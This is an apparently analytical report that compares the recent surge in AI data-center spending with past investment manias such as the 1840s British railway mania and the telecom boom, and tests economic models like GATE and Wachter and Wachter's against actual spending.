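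The $63 billion deal nearly failed. Some of the banks considered pulling out because they thought the interest rate was too low for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, negotiated with them over a weekend and agreed to higher rates and stronger protection against losses. The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds backed by their loans as early as the first quarter of 2027. They have promised to cap the interest rate on the loans, so they could lose money if market rates rise before they sell the bonds.

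The Wall Street Journal reported that the investment firm Apollo still hadn't sold all the debt from Broadcom's earlier $35 billion deal, but Apollo says it has sold all of it. Brill says lenders now want faster repayment, stronger leases and finished buildings rather than construction projects.

These problems show that finance limits companies like CoreWeave and Lambda, but not yet the largest companies. Microsoft spent less than planned because capacity arrived late, not because it lacked money, and Amazon is still increasing its spending. When lenders avoid a small cloud company, a hyperscaler can build the data center itself or guarantee the rent. Tighter credit has therefore mainly changed who pays for data centers and who bears the losses. It has had much less effect on how many companies build. This can't continue indefinitely, because each guarantee uses up some of the stronger company's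 ability to borrow. Mark Zandi of Moody's warns that AI could be the first part of the economy to get into difficulty if interest rates stay this high for more than another quarter or two.

Finance would be a much tighter limit on the surge in GATE. At the third quarter's pace, the four largest spenders generate roughly $740 billion a year in operating cash flow. If lenders funded 60% of each purchase, those companies could invest about $1.8 trillion a year, well above what S&P expects for 2027. To invest the $25 trillion that GATE's planner spends in its first year, they would need lenders to fund 97%. American companies of every kind sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, and at that rate they would take almost nine years to raise $25 trillion.

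## Past investment manias as a guide

GATE's planner invests 24% of world output in AI in its first year. In 1847, at the height of the British railway mania, private investors put 7.3% of Britain's gross domestic product (GDP) into railways, one of the largest shares investors have ever devoted to a new technology. Past surges can help a modeler decide how much AI investment is plausible, how fast it could rise and how far it could fall.

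### British railways in the 1840s

Railway companies needed Parliament's approval to force landowners to sell them land. A company took a small deposit on each share, applied to Parliament, and collected the rest in instalments, known as calls, as it built the line. The data in Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, give these yearly figures:

| Year | Miles approved | Investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Railway revenue (£ million) |
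|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 4.5 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 5.0 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 6.1 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 7.5 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 8.4 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 9.8 |
| 1849 | – | 24.8 | 4.2% | 11.4 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 12.7 |
| 1851 | – | 9.9 | 1.8% | 14.4 |

Railway investment rose almost ninefold in three years, and in 1847 it made up half of all British investment. Nearly all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

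Railway share prices peaked in July 1845 and fell 64% by October 1849, but investment kept rising until 1847 because shareholders paid for their shares in instalments, known as calls. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives the example of a £20 share with a £1 deposit. Its buyer could owe another £19 over the next few years, whatever happened to the share's price. The calls drained investors' cash and pushed up interest rates, and many people partly blamed them for a financial panic in late 1847. Companies kept building even then, because a half-finished line earned nothing.

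Many people at the time also blamed the calls for the falling share prices, and expected prices to recover once construction stopped. Odlyzko thinks they overlooked the real problem, that the new lines would never earn enough. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%. Together, these errors would reduce the 7% return that promoters had typically projected to about 2.5%. In 1849, companies slashed their dividends and the public learned that George Hudson, the most famous railway promoter, had manipulated his companies' accounts.

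### The telecom boom

Congress opened American telephone markets to more competition in 1996, just as internet and mobile phone use was taking off. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and say that market forecasts of the industry's future proved highly inaccurate. Capital spending by publicly traded telecom companies, from Doms, in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, was:

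| Year | Spending | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $47 billion | 0.6% |
| 2000 | $121 billion | 1.2% |
| 2001 | About $91 billion | 0.9% |
| 2002 | $49 billion | 0.4% |

Other estimates of the peak run from 1% to 1.5% of GDP, depending on which companies and equipment they include.

Telecom companies sold bonds and shares to pay for their networks, and some also borrowed from their suppliers, as Anthropic now does from Broadcom. In 1998, the equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a startup that was buying Lucent's products. Lucent refused to lend more in the spring of 2001. Winstar filed for bankruptcy that April, and Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest network owners, failed within the next 15 months.

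The networks had far more capacity than anyone needed. WorldCom executives said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or more than twelvefold growth a year, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the claimed rate would require about 2,000 times as much capacity, compared with eight times at the actual rate. By 2002, companies were using about 3% of their fiber-optic lines.

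Simple calculations could have raised earlier doubts about the telephone industry's investment. McCarthy's *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* finds that this investment reached 33% of the industry's capital stock in 2000, up from a normal 15% to 20%. Real profits would have had to grow by roughly 9% to 10% a year, instead of 3.5%, to justify it.

Doms also reports that the Federal Reserve's main economic model explained most of the wider boom in investment in computers, software and communications equipment, but not the bust that followed. The model assumes that companies want the most profitable stock of equipment. It predicted that investment would grow 24.4% a year from 1994 to 1998, mainly because prices were falling, and actual growth was 25.2%. For 2001, it predicted a 7.9% rise, but investment fell 7.8%.

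### American railroads and electricity

American railroads relied much more on debt. Companies raised more than three-quarters of the money for construction by selling bonds, many of them to Europeans. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, estimates that construction averaged about 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s and peaked at nearly 5% in the early 1870s. Advisor Perspectives (2025) cites the analyst Paul Kedrosky's estimate of 6%.

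European investors lost their appetite for American railroads after war broke out between France and Prussia in 1870. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific railroad, but by early 1873 he had raised only $14 million, and he began lending the railroad his depositors' money. His bank failed that September. Within two years, a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest and construction of new lines had almost stopped. Construction later recovered and went through further booms and busts before the end of the century.

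Spending on electrification is harder to measure, because utilities, factories and households each paid for part of it. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, which spread out the investment. Utility holding companies borrowed heavily during the 1920s, and one of the largest, Samuel Insull's, collapsed in 1932.

### Comparing the surges

In the following table, spending is one year's investment in the new network, not adjusted for inflation, and GDP is for the same country and year. The rise runs from just before the surge to the peak, and the fall from the peak until spending leveled off.

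| Surge | Peak share of GDP | Rise in spending | Fall in spending | Main financing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | 2.0% | 58% a year for 5 years | 56% in 4 years | Partly paid shares |
| British railways, 1840s | 7.3% | 106% a year for 3 years | 77% in 4 years | Partly paid shares |
| American railroads, 1870s | 5–6% | – | New lines almost stopped | Bonds |
| American telecoms | 1.2% | 21% a year for 5 years | 60% in 2 years | Bonds, shares and loans |

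By comparison, Wachter and Wachter expect capital spending by the five largest AI investors to equal 2.4% of American GDP in 2026.

### Turning history into a spending limit

A modeler could use the fastest of these surges to limit spending in a simulation. British railways' share of GDP roughly doubled each year on the way up, and its largest gain in a single year was 2.7 percentage points. That suggests the rule

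share(next year) ≤ the smallest of 2 × share(this year), share(this year) + 2.7 points, and 7.3%

If GATE's planner had to follow this rule, spending on AI hardware would rise from 0.18% of world output to the 7.3% ceiling in six years. At GATE's starting level of output, that ceiling is about $8 trillion a year. Without the ceiling, spending would still take 12 years to reach 24%.

The choice of historical example matters a great deal. With steady growth in hardware's share, the time needed to go from 0.18% to 7.3% would be:

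| Source of the growth rate | Yearly growth in share of output | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| American telecoms | 14% | 28 |
| Davidson's spending rule | 21% | 19 |
| British railways, 1830s | 52% | 9 |
| British railways, 1840s | 94% | 6 |

Davidson's rate is higher than the telecom boom's but far lower than that of either railway mania. His ceiling of 10% of world output is somewhat above the British peak.

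The historical shares are for single countries, but GATE covers the whole world. A 7.3% ceiling applied only to the American economy would allow about $2.3 trillion a year, less than a third of the worldwide figure. American railroads could also borrow from abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do, so the worldwide ceiling is on the high side.

A simulation also needs a way for spending to fall. One option is to give each year some chance of a bust, in which spending drops by 55% to 75% over two to four years. Past manias provide a reasonable range for the size of the drop, but there are too few of them to estimate the yearly chance of a bust.

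### How far the comparison holds

People tend to remember the manias that were largest or ended badly, so a modeler who uses only notorious cases will probably make busts too common. *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) describes the British railway mania of the 1830s as a huge, wildly speculative episode that eventually made investors a good profit, despite an early crash in share prices. It also describes a neglected mania in the 1860s that involved about as much railway investment as in the 1840s, though much less relative to the economy. The 7.3% ceiling, by contrast, may be too low, because a future boom could easily exceed the highest value in such a small sample.

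None of these technologies could replace workers across the economy. In 1847, British railways earned revenue equal to only 1.4% of GDP, so most of the money for construction had to come from outside investors. AI could eventually earn much more by doing work that people now get paid for. If it earned 20% of output and its owners reinvested half, spending would reach 10% of output without outside money, and a fixed ceiling based on railways would be too low. A modeler could instead apply the historical limit in the early years, when AI companies depend most on outside investors, and raise it as AI revenue grows.

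Chips also wear out much faster than track or fiber. Willison (2025) quotes Kedrosky as saying that AI companies "aren’t building century-long infrastructure". If 30% of chips wear out each year, as in GATE, spending 7.3% of output every year could maintain a stock worth only 24% of a year's output. If the equipment wore out at 5% a year, the same spending could maintain a stock worth 146% of a year's output.

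This difference also changes the effect of a bust. British railway investment stayed below a third of its 1847 level throughout the 1850s, but the network still grew from 6,621 miles in 1850 to 10,433 in 1860, and revenue doubled. If AI companies bought chips equal to 60% of their existing stock in a year and then cut purchases by 60%, they would be buying only 24% of the old stock while 30% wore out, so total computing power would shrink. A simulation that copied the fall in railway spending would produce a much worse setback for AI than railways suffered.

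### What wartime economies managed

Countries at war have devoted much larger shares of output to a single purpose. In 1814, during the war with Napoleon, the British government spent £107 million, or 36% of a GDP of about £300 million. It borrowed about a third of the money. The investor Tunguz estimates in *Just how much are we spending on AI* that the United States spent 12.3% of GDP on the First World War in 1918 and 37.8% on the Second in 1944.

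Spending 24% of output, as in GATE, is therefore physically possible. But wartime governments could impose taxes and ration consumer goods, and they spent much of the money on soldiers, food and simple supplies. GATE's planner has powers more like a wartime government's than a private company's, so the wartime figures are a better guide to a state-run AI program than to a private boom.

Supporters of the railway mania used the same comparison. They argued that if Britain could spend over £100 million a year fighting Napoleon, it could afford a similar amount for railways 30 years later, when it was richer. This was a reasonable argument about what the country could afford, but it didn't mean there would be enough passengers and freight for the railways.

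### Rational learning or shared mistakes

A boom and crash in share prices doesn't necessarily mean that investors were foolish. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, show how rational investors could produce the same pattern. In their model, a few small companies try a new technology, and investors learn from the results how much it would raise or lower the whole economy's productivity. After eight years, the economy either switches to the technology permanently or leaves it to the small companies. It switches if the expected gain in productivity is at least

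minimum gain = −ln(1 − κ) / A + ½ × (γ − 1) × A × σ²

Here κ is the cost of switching as a fraction of the economy's capital, γ is risk aversion and σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain. The value of A, about 18 in the main example, reflects how many years the economy has left to benefit. With a switching cost of 10% and a risk aversion of 4, the minimum gain is about 3.9 percentage points a year, of which 0.6 points cover the cost of switching and 3.3 compensate for the risk.

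At first, uncertainty raises the small companies' share prices. A company that will grow at either 0% or 8% a year, with equal probability, will on average be 2.5 times its current size after 18 years, while one certain to grow at 4% will only double. Investors need little compensation for this risk because the companies are too small for their failure to make anyone much poorer.

Good results then raise share prices further, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will switch. Once that happens, a disappointing technology would make everyone poorer, so investors require a higher return to hold shares that depend on it. Eventually the higher required return outweighs the good news, and share prices fall even though the technology is succeeding. In 50,000 simulated histories, only about 2% of new technologies led to a switch. In those cases, the small companies' ratio of market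 value to book value fell by 2.9 on average over five years.

Investors in the model never expect this fall, because they don't know in advance which technologies will succeed. Historians see a regular pattern of bubbles partly because they study the successful ones. The model also fits some details of the internet boom. Between 1997 and 2002, shares on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange became about twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market, and their volatility tripled.

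But the model explains share prices much better than it explains construction. In the model, the companies testing the technology are infinitely small relative to the economy, so they can't produce a surge in total investment. Its share prices can also crash even if profits don't disappoint, whereas many real railway and telecom companies earned much less than their investors expected.

Odlyzko argues that investors made the same mistake and reinforced each other's confidence. They had learned from the mania of the 1830s that railway shares could crash and still pay off, so they treated the losses of the late 1840s as temporary. Newspapers and local campaigns spread enthusiasm for new lines. Skeptics had warned of disaster so early that people stopped believing them when it didn't happen.

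Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846, public information was enough to show that the plans couldn't pay on average. A rough calculation supports him. By then, Parliament had approved enough lines to bring the network to about 10,000 miles by the early 1850s. To earn as much per mile as in 1845, the industry would have needed £25 million of revenue a year, four times its actual revenue. It didn't earn that much until 1860.

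Other economic historians disagree, and find that dividends, growth and risk explain railway share prices throughout the mania. That would weaken the case that the stock market was irrational, but the extra lines would still have been unprofitable. Odlyzko's account is more useful for simulating construction. A modeler could represent it with adaptive expectations that start from the last similar boom and change slowly.

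### Testing for an AI bubble

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* reviews several ways to test for a bubble while it is happening. The simplest compares a share's price with the value of the company's expected future profits. The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, so two analysts with slightly different forecasts could disagree about whether an AI company is overpriced. If investors require a 9% return, a company whose profits will grow at 4% a year forever is worth 20 times next year's profit, but at 6% growth it is worth 33 times.

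Explosive-root tests use only the history of prices. They fit an equation such as

price(next period) = ρ × price(this period) + a random change

to many different stretches of the data. If ρ is greater than 1, price increases tend to build on themselves. But prices can behave this way for good reasons if profits are growing unusually fast. Nvidia's revenue from data centers reached $75.2 billion in a single quarter in early 2026, so rapid growth in its share price wouldn't prove that investors had lost touch with reality.

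A third method, the log-periodic power law, identifies prices that rise faster and faster, with increasingly frequent swings. Its supporters treat this pattern as a warning that a crash is near. The method requires careful calibration and, like explosive-root tests, can't show what the shares should be worth.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* proposes combining these tests with measures of investor enthusiasm and of how quickly capital spending pays for itself. It concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas, such as highly valued private AI developers, app companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects. It finds more support for the valuations of the largest public infrastructure companies, which already have large revenues and high margins. These conclusions are reasonable, but they rest on weighing different kinds of evidence rather than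 on a decisive test. The paper also cites 2019 research that found that sharp rises in an industry's share prices make a crash more likely without necessarily lowering average returns.

A modeler who correctly predicted a fall in share prices still wouldn't know when construction would slow. British railway shares peaked two years before spending did, while American telecom shares and spending both peaked in 2000.

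## AI capital spending from 2023 to 2026 against the models

Five American companies do most of the world's measurable investment in AI data centers. Wachter and Wachter built a yearly series for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mainly from filings with the US securities regulator:

| Year | Capital spending | Change | Share of US GDP | Share of US private fixed investment | Share of GWP |
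|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | – | 0.6% | 3.3% | 0.15% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | −3% | 0.5% | – | 0.14% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 51% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 0.21% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 69% | 1.2% | 7.1% | 0.34% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 98% | 2.4% | 13.7% | 0.65% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 44% | 3.4% | 19.2% | 0.91% |

The last column assumes that GWP was $110 trillion in 2024 and grows at 3% a year. The shares of US GDP are overstated because the spending is worldwide. If about half of it takes place in the United States, in line with the country's share of data center capacity, the 2026 figure is closer to 1.2%.

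Spending has since run ahead of the 2026 forecast. Fitzgerald reports that in January the four largest spenders expected to spend at least $640 billion for the year, and that by October they expected $720 billion to $740 billion. Oracle, which is not among the four, would add about $65 billion. The four had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance leaves roughly $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter. That is about what they spent in the third quarter, when spending rose 22% from the second.

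By late October, companies had given no formal guidance for 2027 and had described the year only in general terms. Wachter and Wachter estimated each company's spending from its leases, contracts and production plans. Gibson reports that S&P forecasts more than $1.3 trillion, but that figure includes a sixth company, SpaceX, which owns xAI. Wachter and Wachter's total for the same six companies is $1.15 trillion.

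### What the series counts

Through 2025, the series uses fiscal years for Microsoft, ending in June, and Oracle, ending in May, but it switches both companies to roughly calendar years for 2026. The quarterly figures in Wachter and Wachter's appendix imply that in calendar 2025 Microsoft spent about $83 billion, not $65 billion, and Oracle about $34 billion, not $21 billion. With those figures, the five companies spent about $413 billion in 2025, and growth in 2026 is 83% instead of 98%.

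The series leaves out xAI and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which together spent about $40 billion in 2025. It also misses chips that Oracle's customers pay for in advance or supply themselves. Wachter and Wachter think that at the height of Oracle's expansion, the computing equipment going into its data centers could be worth up to twice what the company reports.

Some of the spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, robots and satellites. Carpinelli and colleagues collected the companies' descriptions of their 2025 plans. Microsoft planned to spend nearly all of its $80 billion on AI data centers, Amazon the "vast majority" of its $100 billion on AI, and Alphabet the majority of its $75 billion on servers and data centers of all kinds.

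Counting only capital spending above the 2022 level as AI spending gives a cautious estimate of $226 billion in 2025 and $600 billion in 2026. These figures are probably too low, because the same method gives only $71 billion for 2024, when Epoch AI counted about $108 billion in AI chip sales worldwide. Companies evidently bought some AI chips in place of other equipment.

### Why imported chips shrink the effect on GDP

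If an American company buys a $4 million server assembled in Mexico, investment rises by $4 million. Imports also rise by $4 million, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the purchase itself adds nothing to American output.

This explains why economists' accounts of the boom differed so much. Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software made up 92% of the growth in American demand in the first half of 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports and found a much smaller effect on GDP. Subtracting imports lowered technology investment's contribution to annualized growth in the first quarter from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. The contribution after imports was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Over the nine months, technology investment accounted for about a fifth of growth, less than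 consumers contributed.

Finished data centers also add to GDP by selling computing services, and Carpinelli and colleagues expect those sales to become about as large as the investment. None of this affects a comparison with GATE, because the world as a whole has no imports.

### The level and growth of spending in each model

*GATE*'s $25 trillion for 2025 is about 66 times what the five companies spent that year. The model starts with $200 billion of AI hardware spending, close to the companies' $226 billion in 2024, so the gap comes from the planner's first decision, not the starting data. If the companies' spending kept growing at 69% a year, the table's average for 2024 to 2027, it would reach $25 trillion in 2033.

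The timing of investment differs as much as the level. The planner's spending jumps 125-fold in the first year, while the companies' spending has grown faster each year since 2023. Adding standard adjustment costs doesn't remove this mismatch. Wachter and Wachter point out that with the usual quadratic formula, investment growth slows over time after a single piece of good news, whereas actual growth sped up through 2026.

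Davidson's spending rule has the opposite problem. The table applies his continuous growth rate of 22%, and the 40% above which he would have been surprised, to the companies' 2024 total:

| Year | Five companies | Growth at 22% | Growth at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $226 billion | $226 billion | $226 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion | $282 billion | $337 billion |
| 2026 | $755 billion | $351 billion | $503 billion |
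| 2027 | $1,090 billion | $437 billion | $750 billion |

Actual spending has exceeded even the path that the *Takeoff speeds report* said would be surprising. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the report was forecasting chip production after most chip plants had already switched to AI. It noted that AI chip sales were then growing at about 30% a year, but dismissed that rate as a guide because AI chips were probably displacing other chips. That displacement has lasted longer and been larger than the report's rule allows.

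In his model, investment also takes off only when AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, which would be worth about $3 trillion a year. Nobody can measure that percentage directly, but actual spending took off in 2024, when AI revenue was a tiny fraction of $3 trillion. Even in March 2026, Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year. Real investors seem to have responded to what they expected AI to do.

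### Training costs

Davidson's rule is more accurate for training runs. He started from a cost of about $10 million for PaLM, Google's largest language model in 2022, and guessed that the largest run of 2030 would cost $4 billion, which implies growth of 2.1 times a year. After a wake-up, the rate rises to 2.6 times a year. The measured cost of training the largest models has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2 to 2.9.

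| Year | Davidson's path to 2030 | Same path with a wake-up in 2023 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million (PaLM) |
| 2023 | $21 million | $21 million | Tens of millions each for chips and staff (GPT-4) |
| 2025 | $95 million | $147 million | $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
| 2027 | $423 million | $1.0 billion | Over $1 billion if the trend continues |

The estimates mostly include only the cost of the part of a chip's life that a training run uses up, so buying the chips costs a developer far more. Davidson's figures are similar to rental prices. He thought large companies might pay about a third as much, which would put actual costs further ahead of his path. GPT-4.5 was released in early 2025, so its estimate is a poor guide to the cost of the newest models.

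The rule was more accurate for training spending than for total spending because two errors partly canceled out. Chip purchases grew faster than Davidson expected, but the share of chips used in a single training run grew more slowly. The estimated cost of training GPT-4.5 is only 0.1% to 0.2% of one year's capital spending by the five companies. Davidson caps the largest run at 10% of world computing power, so it could still grow roughly 50- to 100-fold just by using a larger share of existing chips. That is near the top of the range he expected to remain in 2030. The 50- to 100-fold figure is very rough because capital spending also buys buildings and equipment for other uses.

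### A rule, a financing limit or rising expectations

The growth rate of the companies' spending kept rising, so a rule with a fixed growth rate doesn't describe it well. A rule that ties spending to sales doesn't describe it well either. Revenue at the three largest cloud businesses was growing at well above 20% a year in 2025, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, but capital spending grew by 69%. A modeler could fit the data by changing the rule's growth rate every year, but the rule then couldn't predict future spending.

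Three of the four largest spenders kept expanding after their free cash flow turned negative, and Oracle, which has heavy debts, increased its spending fastest, from $7 billion in 2024 to a forecast $65 billion in 2026. If finance had determined how fast spending grew, spending should have followed cash flow, and the companies with the weakest finances should have expanded least. Customers' advance payments helped fund Oracle's increase, so it is evidence about the limits of Oracle's own balance sheet more than about credit in general.

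Rising expectations fit the spending better than perfect foresight does. Each of the four largest spenders raised its 2026 plans between January and July, which an investor with perfect foresight would never need to do. The companies also made commitments that last for years. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, grew from $92.7 billion to $196.6 billion in the nine months to March 2026, and some won't begin until its 2031 fiscal year. Customers' contracts suggest that they are optimistic too. Microsoft's contracted future revenue from business customers doubled in a year to $627 billion.

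Higher spending plans don't always mean more computing power. When Meta raised its 2026 forecast by $10 billion in April, it mainly cited higher component prices. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late. Expectations seem to explain why companies want so much capacity, while production limits affect how much they get and what they pay.

Better data could separate these explanations. A fall in Meta's advertising income unrelated to AI would help test whether financing limits its investment, since a company with ample credit would keep building. Researchers could regularly survey managers about what they expect AI to earn and compare the answers with their spending plans. Prices and delivery times for chips, memory and turbines would help distinguish weaker demand from a shortage of supply. Total capital spending can't do this, because a shortage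 can raise prices while reducing deliveries.

### Working backward from investment

In a June 2026 paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. They infer this from the companies' spending.

The model has two sectors, AI and everything else. In each, output is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

where K is the sector's capital and z is its productivity. Only AI has rare booms, in which z suddenly jumps. The amount of capital that companies want is proportional to z, so after a boom they have too little and rush to buy more. With a boom of the size that Wachter and Wachter infer, AI output rises by 93% at once and reaches 2.7 times its old level when the new capital is in place.

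The size of the boom comes from a short calculation. The companies start with a stock worth K, enlarge it in the first year to suit the new productivity, and then replace what wears out for three years. If they invest a total of I over the four years and lose a fraction δ of the stock each year, then

boom = (I/K + 1 − δ) / (1 + 3δ)

Investment of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, a starting stock of $620 billion and depreciation of 25% give (3.95 + 0.75) / 1.75, or about 2.7.

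Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030:

| Additional booms | Probability | AI's share of output afterward | Total gain in GDP from AI | Yearly AI investment afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

After 2030, the yearly chance of a boom falls to about 4%. This figure comes from American share prices, on the assumption that they imply long-run dividend growth of about 7% a year. If no boom occurs in 2029 or 2030, the expected gain in GDP by 2050 is about 30%, and 80% of simulated outcomes lie between 5% and 58%.

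Only the 5% gain in the first row comes from investment data. The second and third rows depend on a 50% probability of a boom, which Wachter and Wachter assumed because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether one will happen. Those rows are better read as scenarios than as what investors expect. The 5% gain is far above the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, but tiny compared with the growth in GATE. Potlogea and Ho found that even with all of GATE's optional frictions switched on, including one that stops workers from changing tasks, the economy grows by 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks.

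The first row also shows that spending can fall sharply even when companies were right to invest. In that scenario, AI becomes 2.7 times as productive, but the companies' spending ends up 60% below the 2027 estimate, because once they have enough chips they only need to replace old ones. The fall is as large as the one in American telecoms after 2000.

### Whether companies invest rationally

The calculation works only if companies invest until the last dollar just earns its required return. Wachter and Wachter argue that managers have a strong reason to be careful, because their companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow along with spending. In their model, each dollar of AI capital must earn 40 cents a year after running costs, so the enlarged stock of about $1.67 trillion would need to earn roughly $670 billion a year, up from about $250 billion before the boom.

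This argument is stronger for Oracle than for companies that paid for most of their data centers out of cash until 2026. Bankruptcy also can't happen in the model, which assumes that financing is always available. Even a real threat of bankruptcy doesn't make forecasts accurate. Investment in British railways was £4.8 million in 1843 and totaled £92 million over the next four years. With an assumed 5% depreciation, the same formula implies that railways had become about 1.7 times as productive. The new lines then earned far less than promoters had promised, so the formula would have measured the promoters' confidence rather than the railways' actual returns.

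Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that companies racing for the same customers may build too much in total. To check the effect of a race, they repeat the calculation for each company separately. The implied boom is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They find it reassuring that all five are high. This is weak evidence against overbuilding, because a company that plans to take customers from its rivals will also invest heavily, and the formula treats that investment as a sign of higher productivity. Oracle's figure probably reflects its hope of becoming a much larger cloud company.

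Companies may also be investing for booms that haven't happened yet. In the model, a 50% chance of a boom next year raises the amount of capital companies want by 78%. If companies already held that belief by 2027, AI would need to have become only about 1.5 times as productive to justify the same spending. Wachter and Wachter rule this out by assuming that nobody anticipates the 2029 and 2030 booms before 2028. They accept that this is unrealistic, but say that earlier anticipation would make the boom somewhat smaller, which seems to understate the effect.

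Other errors would make the true figure higher than 2.7. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI and the other half has stayed constant, the implied boom rises to 4.4. Companies with market power or cautious managers would also invest less than the technology justifies. The 2.7 is a reasonable summary of the optimism behind the spending, but it doesn't measure how much AI has improved.

### How much of the gap each friction could explain

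The frictions in earlier sections reduce investment by very different amounts. One way to compare them is to count how many times each reduction would have to be applied to close the 66-fold gap between spending in GATE and actual spending in 2025. An eightfold reduction explains about half of the gap, because applying it twice would reduce spending 64-fold.

| Friction | Effect on investment | Share of the gap it could explain |
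|---|---|---|
| Limits on how fast spending can grow | At most $400–540 billion in the first year, based on railway investment in the 1840s and the penalty for changing spending | 92–99% |
| Limits on finance | At most $1.8 trillion a year, if lenders fund 60% of purchases | Up to 63%, but companies were well below this limit |
| Benefits that investors don't collect | 15% lower, from sales of AI models, to 90% lower, if investors expect a tenth of the benefits | 4–55% |
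| Doubt about success | 38% lower in GATE, with the research wedge also on, to 89% lower, if the chance of success is 10% | 11–53% |
| Wish to smooth consumption | 33–61% lower, with η at 3 or 6 | 10–23% |
| Value of waiting | 13–40% lower, at moderate volatility | 3–12% |
| Extra return for risk | 10% lower, if the required return rises by three percentage points | 3% |

The shares don't add up to 100%, because the frictions overlap and several of the larger effects are hypothetical. Limits on how fast spending can grow could explain almost the whole gap in the first year, but they matter less over time. At the railway rate, spending could double every year, so the limit would be above $25 trillion after seven years.

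A lasting gap would need another explanation, and fairly ordinary doubts about the chance of success and the investor's share of the gains would be enough. A decade of heavy spending that brought full automation forward by only two years would be worth up to $5 trillion a year to the world. An investor who expected to collect a tenth of that and saw a 50% chance of success could justify spending $250 billion a year, which is less than the five companies spent in 2025.
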